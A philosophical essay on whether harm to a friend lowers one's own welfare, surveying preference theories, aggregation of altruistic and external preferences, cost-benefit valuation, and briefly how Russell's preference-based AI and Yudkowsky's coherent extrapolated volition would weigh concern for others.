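Other philosophers think concern for the other person is central to love, and see no need to bring in the lover's own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes personal love, roughly, as caring about someone for his own sake, as the person he is. Jollimore (2021) holds that a friend's good gives us reasons directly, just as our own good does. Making a friend happy may make us happy too, but the aim is the friend's happiness. Our emotions also "spill over" to our friends, so Ann might be embarrassed by Ben's gaffe or proud of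 his success.

This seems to describe Ann's response to Ben's blindness fully without mentioning H. She is distressed for him and wants to help him. If someone asked her what she had lost herself, she might well think they had missed the point. Feinberg's account is compatible with all this, since it too requires Ann to care about Ben for Ben's own sake. But if her concern and distress are enough to explain how she responds, her response is not evidence that she has suffered a further loss.

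### Friendship as a good in itself

Objective list theorists can explain R more simply. If friendship is one of the things that make a life go well, then Ann is worse off without it, even if she is cheerful again after two months and no longer wants it back. It is easier to see how Ben's affection might be good for her than how her own concern for him could be, since her concern takes time, money and sometimes sleep. But a list theorist could say that caring about another person and being cared about in return is a good way to live, just as understanding something is good even if it took years of tedious work.

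This does not support H. If Ben goes blind and he and Ann become closer, she has lost nothing on the list and may even have gained something.

How long R lasts depends on whether the good on the list is friendship in general or a particular friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the question of whether we may "trade up" when someone new comes along. If the good is friendship in general, a new friend as close as Ben would eventually make up for losing him. But such friendships take time, and someone who loses a friend of thirty years at the age of seventy is unlikely to have a new friendship that lasts as long. If the good is this particular friendship, no other friendship can replace it, although other good things might outweigh the loss.

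We must also decide when Ann's friendship with Ben ended. If the good of friendship lies in what friends do together, Ann lost nearly all of it when they said their final goodbye, and his drowning took almost nothing more from her. If it lies in two people caring about each other, it lasted as long as Ben lived on the island and thought of her, and she lost it without noticing when he drowned.

Now suppose Ben doesn't drown but becomes so happy on his island that he never thinks of Ann again. She still thinks of him fondly and believes he does the same. Their mutual caring has ended, so R is the same as if he had drowned. Anyone who thinks his drowning would be worse for her must therefore believe in H as well. But many people would probably say it is worse for Ann to be forgotten than to be loved until he died. If they are right, Ben's feelings for Ann can affect her welfare without her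 knowledge, but it doesn't follow that his fate can too.

### Whether a harm must change Ann herself

In "The Limits of Well-Being" (1992), Shelly Kagan develops the idea that nothing can affect a person's welfare without changing that person's body or mind. If Ann never learns that Ben has forgotten her or that he has drowned, neither event changes her, so this idea threatens both R and H.

Kagan's limit is less restrictive than the experience requirement, because a change in Ann's body could matter even if she never felt it. It also allows much of what people value in friendship to count towards her welfare. Talking with Ben, learning from him and confiding in him all involve changes in her, and they stop when a friend next door dies. Kagan can agree that she loses them. He has to deny only that she loses anything when Ben is harmed, or stops caring about her, without any change in her.

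In "Me and My Life" (1994), Kagan softens this by distinguishing how well off a person is from how well her life goes. A businessman who dies contented, wrongly believing that his family and colleagues love him, may have had a bad life without being badly off himself. Similarly, her friend's forgetting her might be a flaw in Ann's life without making her worse off. This respects both intuitions, but it gives no single answer to whether his forgetting her was bad for her, and someone who felt sorry about it would presumably feel sorry for Ann rather than for her life.

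One can reply that Ann's friendships are facts about her, even though they involve more than her body and mind. This defends R but not H, because Ann was part of the friendship that ended but had no part in Ben's eyesight. So one can reject Kagan's limit and hold that Ann can lose a friendship without knowing it, while still denying that every harm to Ben is a harm to her.

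## A friend who dies and a friend who never existed

In the cases so far, Ann and Ben were friends before anything happened to him. But a universe can also lack Ben because he never existed. In that universe, Ann has no friendship to lose and no unfulfilled wish about him. Someone who thinks Ben's death would be a great loss to Ann may still doubt that she is missing anything there.

### Four universes without Ben

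We can compare four universes with a baseline in which Ben lives to old age and remains Ann's friend. In the first, he dies after thirty years of friendship and Ann knows it. In the second, he dies at the same time, but a drug then erases Ann's memory of him and her attachment to him. In the third, he never exists, and Ann spends those thirty years with other people, including a close friend, Carla, whom she would not otherwise have met. In the fourth, an exact duplicate takes his place.

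Theories that don't rely on preferences give fairly clear answers, at least in principle. A hedonist adds up the pleasure and pain in each universe and may find that Ann enjoyed herself just as much with Carla. An objective list theorist counts friendship as a good, and Ann has it with Carla. Even a list theorist who thinks no new friend could make up for losing Ben can accept this, because Carla isn't replacing a lost friend, and her friendship with Ann has also lasted thirty years. If Ann had been friendless instead, the list theorist would say she was worse off without Ben, even though she could not know whom she was missing.

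Ben's death can therefore be bad for Ann and still leave her better off than if he had never lived. Suppose the friendship adds 1 unit a year to her welfare, has lasted thirty years and would have lasted another twenty, and her grief takes away 6 units. His death then leaves her 26 units worse off than if he had lived. But she has already gained 30 units from the friendship, so even after her grief she is 24 units better off than if Ben had never existed and nobody had taken his place.

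In the universe where Ben never existed, no event takes him away from Ann. We can still ask whether she is worse off there, because this only requires comparing how well her two lives go.

It matters when the duplicate arrives. If he replaces Ben after thirty years, he is like the undetected twin, and Ann's wishes are still about the boy she knew at school. But if Ben never existed and the duplicate was there from the start, then the duplicate is the boy she knew at school and the one she cares about, so nothing she wants is missing. These two universes could be exactly alike from today onwards, and whether Ann has lost a friend would depend only on her history.

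### Which preferences to judge by

The comparison is harder for a preference theorist because Ann's preferences differ between the universes. A universe without Ben is a poor one by the preferences she has when he exists, but it may lack nothing by those she would have had if he had never existed. More information need not remove this difference, since an Ann who had never met Ben could learn everything about his possible life and feel no more attached to him than to a character in a novel.

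Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, represents such cases with a grid. Each row shows the attitudes a person would have if she led a certain life, and each column is a life those attitudes are about. A positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. The numbers below are invented, and we assume that the strength of attitudes can be compared between the two rows.

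| | Her life with Ben | Her life if Ben never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's ratings if she has Ben | 8 | 2 |
| Ann's ratings if Ben never exists | 5 | 9 |

Suppose we judge by the preferences Ann actually has. If Ben exists, her life with him is better for her, by 8 to 2. If he doesn't, her life without him is better, by 9 to 5. So whichever life she leads is the better one by those preferences.

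Suppose instead that we judge each of Ann's possible lives by the preferences she would have while leading it. Then we compare 8 with 9, and Ann is slightly better off if Ben never exists.

We can use both sets of preferences in at least two ways. If we require them to agree, we get no verdict, since each Ann prefers her own life. If we add up the columns, her life with Ben gets 13 and her life without him gets 11, so she is better off with him.

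Bykvist rejects judging by actual preferences partly because it makes deliberation pointless. Ann can't choose whether Ben ever exists, but she might have to choose between a city where she would meet him and one where she would meet Carla. If the better life is whichever one she ends up leading, she must know what she will do before she can work out what would be best for her. We could avoid this by judging every universe by the preferences she has in ours. But if our universe contains Ben, we have to give her life with Carla a 2, even though she would love that life if she led it.

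Requiring agreement can also go wrong when both sets of preferences do agree. Suppose that Ben is exacting, and that knowing him gives Ann standards which her life barely meets. Bykvist has a grid of ratings that fits this case. If Ann had Ben as a friend, she would rate her life with him at 0 and a life without him at −2. If she didn't, she would rate them at 8 and 6. She prefers the life with Ben either way. Yet she would be indifferent to that life if she led it, and glad of the life without him if she led that one. Bykvist thinks the life without Ben is better for her, and that we should give up the idea that a life must be better for her if she would prefer it in either case.

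Another of his grids makes the case more vividly when applied to friendship. Suppose that knowing Ben turns Ann from someone who would hate any life into someone who would love any life. She would rate both lives, the one with him and the one without him, at 20 if she knew him and at −20 if she didn't. This is artificial, since a real friend would hardly be indifferent between the two. But Ann is indifferent in either case, so the two lives are equal if we go only by her preferences. They are also equal if we add up the ratings each life receives, since both total 0. Yet it is hard to believe that Ben has done nothing for her, when she loves her life with him and would have hated her life without him.

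Bykvist's own rule is to judge each life by how the person would feel about it if she led it. He thinks that how she would feel about it if she didn't lead it is irrelevant to how good it is for her. The rule credits Ben with the 40-unit improvement in the last example. In the original table, it implies that Ann is 1 unit worse off for having known him, which may sound disloyal. But it doesn't imply that she should wish he had never existed, and she doesn't wish that, since by the preferences she has with him she would rate a universe without him at only 2. She could accept that she would have been a little better off with Carla and still reasonably prefer to have Ben.

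One might object that the rule ignores regret. A bereaved Ann wishes Ben had survived, but she would have no such wish if she had never known him. Bykvist considers taking a person's rating of her own life and subtracting the gap between it and her rating of the best alternative. If she rated her life at 20 and the best alternative at 100, she would lose 80 units and have a bad life, at −60, although she strongly favoured it. He replies that a rating of one's life as a whole already includes any regrets. This seems right. Ann's sadness at Ben's death should lower her rating of her life, but the mere possibility of an even better friend should not.

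### When the attachment changes within one life

Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. His grid therefore suits the universe in which Ben never existed better than those in which Ben dies, because Ann's preferences may change when she loses him. The case of Paul, the artist who might become a contented banker, raises this problem of preferences that change within a life.

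Voorhoeve deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of preference. Limited preferences compare situations while the person's own preferences stay fixed. Extended preferences also compare having one set of preferences with having another. Suppose a hedonist plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but has come to prefer steak by the day itself. Only her limited preferences have changed. Her extended preferences still favor whichever dinner gives her the most pleasure, so it is easy to say which is better for her. If Ann valued friends only for the fun they provide, moving on from Ben would be like this. But she also wants to remain someone who cares about him, and the drug would remove that wish along with her memories.

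Suppose we judge each part of Ann's life by the extended preferences she has at the time. If she rates her life 0.5 while grieving and would rate it 0.9 after taking the drug, erasing Ben benefits her. Voorhoeve objects that on this measure, whatever helps Paul keep his love of art is worth less to him than whatever would turn him into a banker. Likewise, photographs of Ben and talks with his sister would be worth less to Ann than anything that helped her forget him.

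If we instead judge her whole future by the preferences she has before the change, a later offer to restore her attachment would count as a benefit to her even if she understood it and firmly refused. Voorhoeve also considers averaging the two sets of preferences, weighted by how long the person holds each. On that view, if Paul spent thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation would still count as good for him even if he saw no point in them.

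Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from coercion or from the subversion of a person's cognitive capacities, since these may discredit her later view of her own welfare. Secretly giving Ann a drug that destroys thirty years of memories seems to be a clear case of subversion, which is a reason to trust her earlier preferences, while gradually losing interest in Ben is not subversion. But if she ends up equally happy and equally indifferent to him in both cases, it is strange for her welfare to depend on how she became indifferent. Perhaps the drug wrongs her in a way that ordinary forgetting doesn't, without leaving her worse off.

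Voorhoeve prefers a list of goods to preference-based measures, and his list would allow for some further loss. He thinks it should include conditions that help people maintain or develop the values and aims they want to have. Someone who drugged Ann would deprive her of such conditions, even if she were happier afterwards. But these are general goods, like the rest of the list, and including them would not show that Ben's death was itself bad for her.

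### Alice and Bobby

John Rawls complained that theories which add up satisfaction treat people as ready to give up any attachment for a more satisfying one. MichaelStJules, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, raised similar worries in a July 2024 essay on the replaceability of desires and attachments and in three more essays in January 2025. The *Radical empathy* series defends "object views", which focus on what people care about rather than on the caring itself. On such a view, helping Ann as someone who cares about Ben means helping Ben, not giving her a different preference that is easier to satisfy.

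The main example comes from *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* (2025). After Bobby's parents die, Alice meets him, adopts him and comes to love him. She is an excellent mother and his life is good overall. But the deaths were traumatic for him, and he would have been better off if his parents had lived. Alice knows this, so for his sake she would prefer that they had lived, even though she would then never have met him.

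The essay asks which outcome is better, judged by Alice's concern for Bobby and leaving aside her other interests and everyone else's. If the parents die, Alice acquires this concern, which makes her prefer that they had lived. If they live, she never acquires it and has no complaint. So whichever outcome we start from, we end up favouring the one in which the parents survive.

If we instead count Alice's satisfied love for Bobby as a benefit to her, his parents' death seems better on her behalf, which she would deny. If we ignore her concern because it exists in only one of the outcomes, we ignore her regret as well. The philosopher Christoph Fehige's antifrustrationism, on which frustrated preferences are bad and satisfied ones are neutral, ranks these two outcomes correctly. But if Bobby had died with his parents, Alice would never have acquired a concern that could be frustrated. Antifrustrationism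 therefore implies that, as far as her concern goes, this would have been just as good as all of them living, which would appall her.

The example is a good objection to treating Alice's love as a benefit that could justify the deaths, but it doesn't show that she is worse off for having adopted Bobby. She may have gained a son and a happier life, and still sincerely wish for his sake that none of it had happened. The essay stipulates that her love is much more selfless than selfish, so her preference is a poor guide to her own welfare. *Some implications of radical empathy* (2025) acknowledges that this kind of empathy may not fit the usual concept of welfare, and that we might then have to revise or abandon that concept. So Bykvist could say that adopting Bobby was better for Alice, and MichaelStJules could say that what she cares about went worse, without contradicting each other.

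The same reasoning gives different results for Ben's death and for his never existing. If Ben has died and Ann knows it, she wishes he had lived, and if he had lived, she would not have wished him dead, so she prefers his survival either way. But if he never existed, none of her wishes are about him, and she has no attachment that gives her grounds for complaint. If he does exist, she is glad of it. Each universe is therefore acceptable by the preferences Ann has in it, and neither is better for her sake.

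*Some implications of radical empathy* also counts dispositions that a person hasn't discovered, so skiing may be good for someone who would love it but has never tried it. Perhaps Ann would likewise have loved Ben's company, and so misses something even in a universe where he never existed. But her disposition is presumably to enjoy people with Ben's humour and kindness, so a duplicate would suit her equally well, and Carla might suit her well enough. This gives Ann a stake in having a friend with those qualities, but not in Ben's existence.

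The approach has more trouble when Ann would prefer the other life whichever one she led. Suppose that if she befriended Ben, she would come to expect so much of friendship that she wished they had never met, and that if she didn't, she would long for such a friend. Bykvist has a similar case about marriage. With his numbers, Ann would rate her own life at −2 and the alternative at 0 if she befriended Ben, and her own life at 6 and the alternative at 8 if she didn't. *Actualism, asymmetry and extinction* suggests following the stronger of these preferences, but both have a strength of 2. Bykvist's rule favours not meeting Ben, since Ann would then be fairly happy with her life instead of slightly unhappy with it. As a verdict about her welfare, this seems much better than a tie.

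### Making attachments and erasing them

These positions have practical consequences for a benefactor who might introduce Ann to a new friend, or offer to erase her memories of Ben, an old friend who has died. The table covers the case where the new friendship would go well, Ann doesn't yet want it, and she is grieving for Ben but wants to remember him.

| How to judge the change | Giving Ann a new attachment | Erasing her attachment to Ben |
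|---|---|---|
| By the preferences she has before it | No direct benefit | Bad for her |
| By the preferences she has in each life or period | Good for her if she then favours her life more | Good for her if she then favours her life more |
| Only where both sets of preferences agree | Good for her only if she would also welcome it beforehand | Usually no verdict |
| By frustrated preferences alone | No direct benefit | Good for her, because it ends the frustration |
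| By what she cares about, as on MichaelStJules's view | No direct benefit, and a drawback if she would regret it | Does nothing for what she is grieving about |

The second row fits the ordinary opinion that a good new friend can improve Ann's life even if she wasn't looking for one. Its implication about erasure is less attractive. *Some implications of radical empathy* treats the dead person as the object of grief, so making the griever forget doesn't give her what she wants, unless she also has a separate wish to be rid of the grief. This explains why Ann might refuse the drug. But the essay leaves open whether a preference still matters once the person no longer has it, and we need to know this to judge her life after the drug.

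*The Desire Machine* describes where the second row might lead, using a thought experiment in which neurosurgery makes a person want everything that actually happens. If we judge changes of desire by the desires people have afterwards, the best desires to have are the easiest to satisfy, and the machine gives people only desires that the world already satisfies. After Ben's death, it would not just make Ann forget him but make her want him to be dead. Judging by earlier desires avoids this, but it seems to condemn nearly every change, including those that come with growing up. One reason is that people tend to bring about what they want, so judging by her present desires, Ann should fear losing any of them. This gives her a good reason not to lose interest in Ben while he is ill and needs nursing, but a much weaker one after he has died, when wanting him alive can't help him.

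The paper's own solution is that a satisfied desire adds more to a person's welfare the more fitting it is, that is, the more its object is worth desiring. A wish that a good friend be dead is hardly fitting, so the machine would do Ann little good by satisfying it. This departs from the idea that people's own attitudes settle what is good for them, though on the paper's view what is worth desiring may differ from one person to another. The solution also doesn't address ordinary forgetting, because if Ann has simply forgotten Ben, she has no unfitting desire about him. And if it is fitting to want Carla's friendship too, the solution doesn't show that Ann is worse off in a universe where Carla was her friend all along.

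Ann can end up with no feelings about Ben either by taking the drug or by living in a universe where he never existed. People who find the drug worse are probably thinking of the thirty years she can no longer remember, or of the Ann who would have refused it. A universe without Ben has no counterpart to either, so his never existing is much harder to count as a loss to her than his death is.

### Ben's own loss

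Whether never existing could be bad for Ben himself is a separate question. John Broome argues that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for him, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that if Ben exists, his existence can be better for him than non-existence, even though non-existence would not have been worse for him if he had never existed. Melinda Roberts treats a person's welfare as zero in a universe without him, so the two can be compared directly, and Parfit suggested that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for him than the alternative. Many people also accept an asymmetry that Jeff McMahan described in 1981, that the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create someone, but the prospect of a happy one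 is little or no reason to create him. William MacAskill objects that any good argument against creating a miserable person would also support creating a happy one. Ann's case doesn't depend on who is right, because she exists in every universe we have compared, so her life can go better or worse for her.

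## Adding up losses when people care about one another

Suppose Ann's own life does go worse when Ben is harmed. Utilitarians judge outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, so if Ben is injured, they seem to have two losses to count, his and Ann's. The total depends on how we describe Ann's caring, and philosophers and economists disagree about whether to count her loss at all.

### Two models of caring

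Write w for a person's own well-being, which is how well things go for them apart from their concern for other people. Ann's grief and the loss of Ben's company lower w_A, because they happen to her. Write U for a person's utility, which includes her concern as well. In the one-way model,

U_A = w_A + c·w_B,

where c now stands for how much Ann cares about Ben. If c is 0 she is indifferent to him, and if c is 1 his well-being matters to her as much as her own. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* extends this model to any number of people. One of its examples is a mother who gives a weight of 1/2 to her partner and to each of her children, and 1/10,000 to everybody else, which is just enough for her to sacrifice herself to save 10,000 strangers.

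In the mutual model, Ann cares about Ben's whole utility, including what he gains and loses by caring about her:

U_A = w_A + a·U_B and U_B = w_B + b·U_A.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

U_A = (w_A + a·w_B)/(1 − ab).

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a well-being of 10, all the caring weights are 0.5, and an injury lowers Ben's well-being by 6.

| Measure | Ann, before and after | Ben, before and after | Fall in the total |
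|---|---|---|---|
| Own well-being | 10, 10 | 10, 4 | 6 |
| Utility, one-way model | 15, 12 | 15, 9 | 9 |
| Utility, mutual model | 20, 16 | 20, 12 | 12 |

In the one-way model, Ann loses half of what Ben loses. In the mutual model, her loss of 3 then lowers Ben's welfare by another 1.5, which lowers hers by another 0.75, and so on. Each person's losses shrink by a factor of ab, here a quarter, from one round to the next, so Ben's add up to 8 and Ann's to 4. This is why ab must be below 1. If both weights were 1, the losses would never shrink. If both were 2, the formula would imply that injuring Ben makes him and Ann better off.

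The difference between 9 and 12 doesn't affect Ann's choices, because with these weights her utility in the mutual model is her one-way utility multiplied by 4/3. So we couldn't tell from what she would give up for Ben whether his injury lowers her utility by 3 or 4. More generally, the economist Theodore Bergstrom notes in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) that, under reasonable conditions, we can rewrite utilities that depend on other people's utilities so that they depend only on everyone's private well-being.

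There is also some reason to doubt that U in the mutual model measures welfare. If Ann and Ben became closer and both weights rose from 0.5 to 0.9, each person's utility would rise from 20 to 100, even though their own well-being stayed at 10. A deeper friendship may well be good for them, but it is hard to believe that it could make their lives five times as good when nothing else had improved.

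### Ten friends or none

If Ben has ten friends who each care about him with a weight of 0.5, the total loss from his injury in the one-way model is 6 + (10 × 3) = 36. If nobody cares about him, the total is 6.

Suppose a hospital has a single dose of a drug, which can prevent either Ben's injury or a much worse injury to a recluse, who has no friends and would lose 30. Adding up utilities favours Ben, by 36 to 30, although the recluse would lose five times as much as Ben himself would. The popularity objection to counting Ann's loss is that the same injury then matters more when it happens to someone with many friends, and lonely people get less help because they are lonely.

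The mutual model doesn't give a sensible total if Ben has ten friends and he and each friend care about each other with a weight of 0.5. Each friend would return a quarter of Ben's loss to him, so together they would return two and a half times his original loss. At that weight, the model works only if he has at most three friends. If Ben cares about each of the ten with a weight of only 0.05, the model gives a total loss of 48, so the popularity objection is stronger here than in the one-way model.

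The objection isn't decisive, since most people think it is worse in one way when the mother of three small children dies than when a hermit does. But they are probably thinking largely of what the children will suffer and go without, which directly affects the children's own well-being. The objection is strongest when Ben's friends never hear of his injury, so that any loss to them comes only through their concern for him.

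### Leaving concern for others out of the total

Ronald Dworkin proposed a general way to avoid such results in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are for how goods and opportunities go to others. A white applicant might support a law school that excludes black applicants because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for them, which is an external one. External preferences can also be kind, as Ann's wish that Ben fare well is. Dworkin thought that the only defensible form of utilitarianism would ignore all external preferences, because counting them makes a person's chance of getting what he wants depend partly on how much respect or affection others have for him. This is the popularity objection.

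Dworkin also called counting external preferences a form of double counting. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that this begs the question, because it looks like double counting only to someone who already thinks these preferences should not count. H. L. A. Hart argued that ignoring them is "undercounting", and C. Edwin Baker called it "half counting", since people who care about others then have only some of their preferences counted.

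I think the answer depends on whether Ann's loss is real.

If a car hits both Ann and Ben, nobody objects to counting both injuries. Likewise, if Ben's injury lowers his welfare by 6 and Ann's by 3, two people are worse off, and a total loss of 9 counts each loss once. But if U_A represents only how Ann ranks outcomes, adding it to U_B counts Ben's injury twice, once as his misfortune and once as her opinion of it. If only preferences about a person's own life count towards that person's welfare, most of Ann's concern for Ben is therefore left out of the total, and no further rule is needed to exclude it.

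Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself. One of his arguments concerns a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences fulfilled because they are Jews. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they cannot be neutral towards a preference that denies this. Chang points out that this argument doesn't cover Ann, who is fond of Ben but has no theory about what he deserves. Chang would still exclude her preference because it favours one person over others, and counting it would let her partiality affect a decision that is supposed to treat everyone equally.

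John Harsanyi, an economist and a leading defender of preference utilitarianism, changed his mind about this. According to Chang, he at first excluded only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, and kept altruistic ones, but by 1988 he had accepted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he allowed that desires about remote matters might stay in a person's own utility function, but insisted on removing them from the social utility function, "together with all other external preferences". On his later view, Ben's injury could lower Ann's utility without her loss adding to the social loss.

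Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (1986) starts from the problem that a theory based only on amounts of utility provides no way to distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging his sadism. Goodin proposes an "input filter" that removes certain kinds of preferences before anyone adds up the rest. He thinks the logic of making decisions by adding up preferences can justify such a filter. If we add up preferences because we respect everyone equally, we have a reason to exclude preferences that conflict with equal respect.

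### What the filter should let through

A filter that removed everything Ann feels about Ben would remove too much. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, distinguishes being happy at other people's happiness from a pure concern for their welfare. He would count the happiness but not the concern, because counting both leads to "multiple counting". If Ann cries over Ben's injury, her distress counts like any other pain, but if she never hears of it, only Ben's loss counts.

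Popular people keep some of their advantage on this view. If Ben's injury makes each of his ten friends miserable enough to lose 1 unit, the total loss is 16 units rather than 6. But this smaller advantage seems much easier to accept, because the friends' misery is something that happens to them, and the hospital would now help the recluse.

Ignoring concern for others can also lead to meddling. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell imagine two opera singers, one who performs for the money and another who would not perform for the money alone but enjoys pleasing an audience. They argue that on Dworkin's theory the second singer should not be allowed to perform, since the preference that makes it worth her while doesn't count. Similarly, if Ann gives up some comfort to nurse Ben and her concern for him isn't counted, a planner has a reason to stop her whenever the comfort she loses outweighs the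 good she does him.

Chang answers by separating how Ann lives from what she can demand of others. She is free to spend her own time and money as she likes, even all of it on Ben. But her affection for him gives the hospital no reason to take the drug from the recluse. This division seems sensible for public decisions, though it means the total is no longer simply a sum of how well off people are.

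### When concern changes a cost-benefit test

Economists face the same problem when they value a park or a safety measure. W. Kip Viscusi and his colleagues asked people in Greensboro, North Carolina, what they would pay to reduce a hazard. On average, people would pay about five times as much to reduce it for everyone in the state as for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for everyone in the United States. So concern for others can account for most of the measured benefit. But including the rest of the country added surprisingly little, which suggests that the answers do not reflect a fixed amount of concern for each person helped.

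Bergstrom shows why adding such amounts to the benefits can be a mistake. In his example, with the friends named Ann and Ben here, two friends share a flat and can rent a larger one for an extra $250 a month. It has a study only Ann would use and a lounge only Ben would use. Each room is worth $100 a month to its user, and each friend would pay $50 a month for the other to have theirs. The benefits therefore seem to total $300, more than the extra rent. But if Ann and Ben split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Each loses $25, plus the equivalent of another $12.50 because the other has also lost $25.

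The mistake is to count Ann's pleasure in Ben's lounge but not her regret at his share of the rent. In the one-way model with weights of 0.5,

U_A + U_B = 1.5 × (w_A + w_B),

so including concern multiplies benefits and costs alike and leaves the recommendation unchanged. The popularity objection arises because the recluse's losses are not multiplied in this way.

Bergstrom's general results concern potentially Pareto-improving projects, whose costs can be divided so that at least one person gains and nobody loses. He assumes pure altruism, meaning that Ann values Ben's well-being as Ben himself sees it. If the sum of what people would pay for their own benefit exceeds the cost, the project is potentially Pareto improving. The reverse doesn't hold, because people sometimes accept a loss for someone they care about.

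The primer on caring gives a simple example of this. Two parents split the cost of an expensive toy, each losing 9 units of well-being, and their child gains 10. The parents don't care about each other, but each cares about the child with a weight of 1, so each parent's utility rises by 1. All three want the toy, yet their total well-being falls by 8. A Pareto improvement in utility can therefore reduce total well-being.

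Bergstrom would probably ask why the parents don't give the child the money. If they can transfer well-being to the child one for one, giving up 9 each would benefit the child by 18 rather than 10. He points out that when everyone could gain from a simple transfer, even a wasteful project can pass as an improvement. He therefore considers situations in which no such transfer is left to make. In those situations, under some technical assumptions, providing more of a public good can be a Pareto improvement only if people's private valuations of a little more of it add up to at least its marginal cost. Because this condition concerns only a little more of the good, a large increase can meet it and be a potential Pareto improvement even though people's private valuations of the whole increase add up to less than its total cost.

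Concern does change the test when it covers only part of the other person's well-being. Michael Jones-Lee studied people who care about others' safety but not about their other interests. If Ann wants Ben to have a safer car and doesn't mind what he pays for it, her concern adds to the benefit without adding equally to the cost. The right measure then lies between the private valuations and the full altruistic ones.

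Economists speak of "existence value" when people value a wilderness or an endangered species they never expect to see. Bergstrom finds this especially hard to separate from altruism. Surveys have asked what a household would pay for a ten percent increase in the number of whooping cranes. A respondent could answer with what she would pay if the cranes depended on her alone, or with the tax she would accept for herself and people like her. Bergstrom thinks a cost-benefit study needs the second answer. When other researchers followed up with people they had surveyed about wildlife, about 40% said they had wanted to do their fair share. Others mentioned the pleasure of knowing that the animals would continue to exist or of having contributed to a good cause.

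Like the wish for cranes, Ann's existence preference is distinct from her concern for how well Ben fares, so it may give no weight to any harm that survival does him. If so, the argument about the flat doesn't show that we can ignore this preference.

### Kindness and malice

Setting c below zero turns the model of friendship into a model of hatred. If three people hate Ben with a weight of −0.5, he loses 6 from his injury and they gain 9 between them, so the total rises by 3. Halving the weight of malicious preferences doesn't help much, because five such enemies would still raise the total. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against a similar example by saying that no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires need not be intense if there are enough Nazis and few enough victims, and concludes that we should exclude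 such preferences entirely rather than discount them.

Harsanyi originally excluded malice because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile feelings don't count. This explains why we might exclude malice and keep kindness. However, counting kindness can do similar damage when there isn't enough to go round. The recluse loses the drug because Ben has friends, even though nobody wishes the recluse harm.

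The problem also matters for machines that learn what people want. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposed designing AI systems that aim only to realise human preferences as fully as possible, and that are uncertain what those preferences are. Russell says in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that such systems should respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are". Some of these preferences are about other people. Russell represents them with caring factors, which correspond to c here, and a negative factor represents malice.

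Suppose Ann cares about Ben with a factor of 0.5, but Ben dislikes Ann and has a factor of −0.5. Then

U_A + U_B = 0.5·w_A + 1.5·w_B.

A machine that maximised this total would help Ben rather than Ann unless its help did her more than three times as much good. It would treat Ann worse because she is kind and Ben is malicious. If the machine ignored Ben's malice, the total would become w_A + 1.5·w_B, which still favours him. The machine would give Ann and Ben equal weight only if it also ignored her kindness.

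Ann does want to help Ben, but the machine would be more generous with her share than she is. By her own utility, she would give something up for Ben only if it did him more than twice as much good as it did her. Even with the malice removed, the machine would give it to him if it did him slightly more than two-thirds as much good as it did her.

### When there is no Ben

All these formulas assume that Ben exists. If he dies, we can take w_B to be how well his life goes as a whole, which an early death usually lowers. But if he never exists, w_B is undefined, and so are U_A and the total. We then cannot use the models to determine whether Ann is better or worse off without him.

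The obvious repair is to drop the term for Ben, or to set w_B at zero, as Melinda Roberts does for people who never exist. Either way, Ann's utility in the one-way example is 10 without Ben and 15 with him, assuming her own well-being is the same. But the size of this difference depends on where we put the zero on the well-being scale. If we add 100 to everyone's well-being score, Ann's loss if Ben never exists rises from 5 to 55. His injury lowers her utility by 3 wherever we put the zero, because only the change in his score matters. To measure the loss from his never existing, we therefore need a zero that isn't arbitrary, presumably the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

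Even with the right zero, the formula leaves out the existence preference. If Ben's life were exactly neutral for him, Ann would lose nothing through her concern if he had never existed, although she might badly want him to exist. We could add a term e to her utility in universes that contain him:

U_A = w_A + c·w_B + e if Ben exists, and U_A = w_A if he doesn't.

But c and e describe an Ann who knows Ben, and both would be zero if she had never heard of him. To say that not knowing him leaves her worse off by c·w_B + e, we must assume that satisfied concern for Ben is a benefit she lacks, rather than something that matters only once she has that concern. The formula can include this assumption but does not justify it.

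## What CEV promises a person who cares about someone else

Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this difficulty at first. It starts from what Ann would want if she were better informed, not from how well off she is, and many of her wishes are about Ben.

### What the AI would take from Ann

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky has the AI filter Ann's wishes only by what she herself would want it to count, which it must establish before it asks what her volition favours. The AI never sorts her wishes into those that concern her own welfare and those that don't. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he just hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the decision, so the AI doesn't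 treat it as part of his volition.

Ann could disown some of her feelings about Ben in the same way. She may be ashamed of jealously wishing that he would lose his other friends, and want the AI to ignore that wish. But she would probably stand by her wish that he live. Dworkin, and later Harsanyi, would have left even that wish out of the social total because it is about somebody else. Under CEV it counts, whether or not Ben's absence would make Ann's own life go worse.

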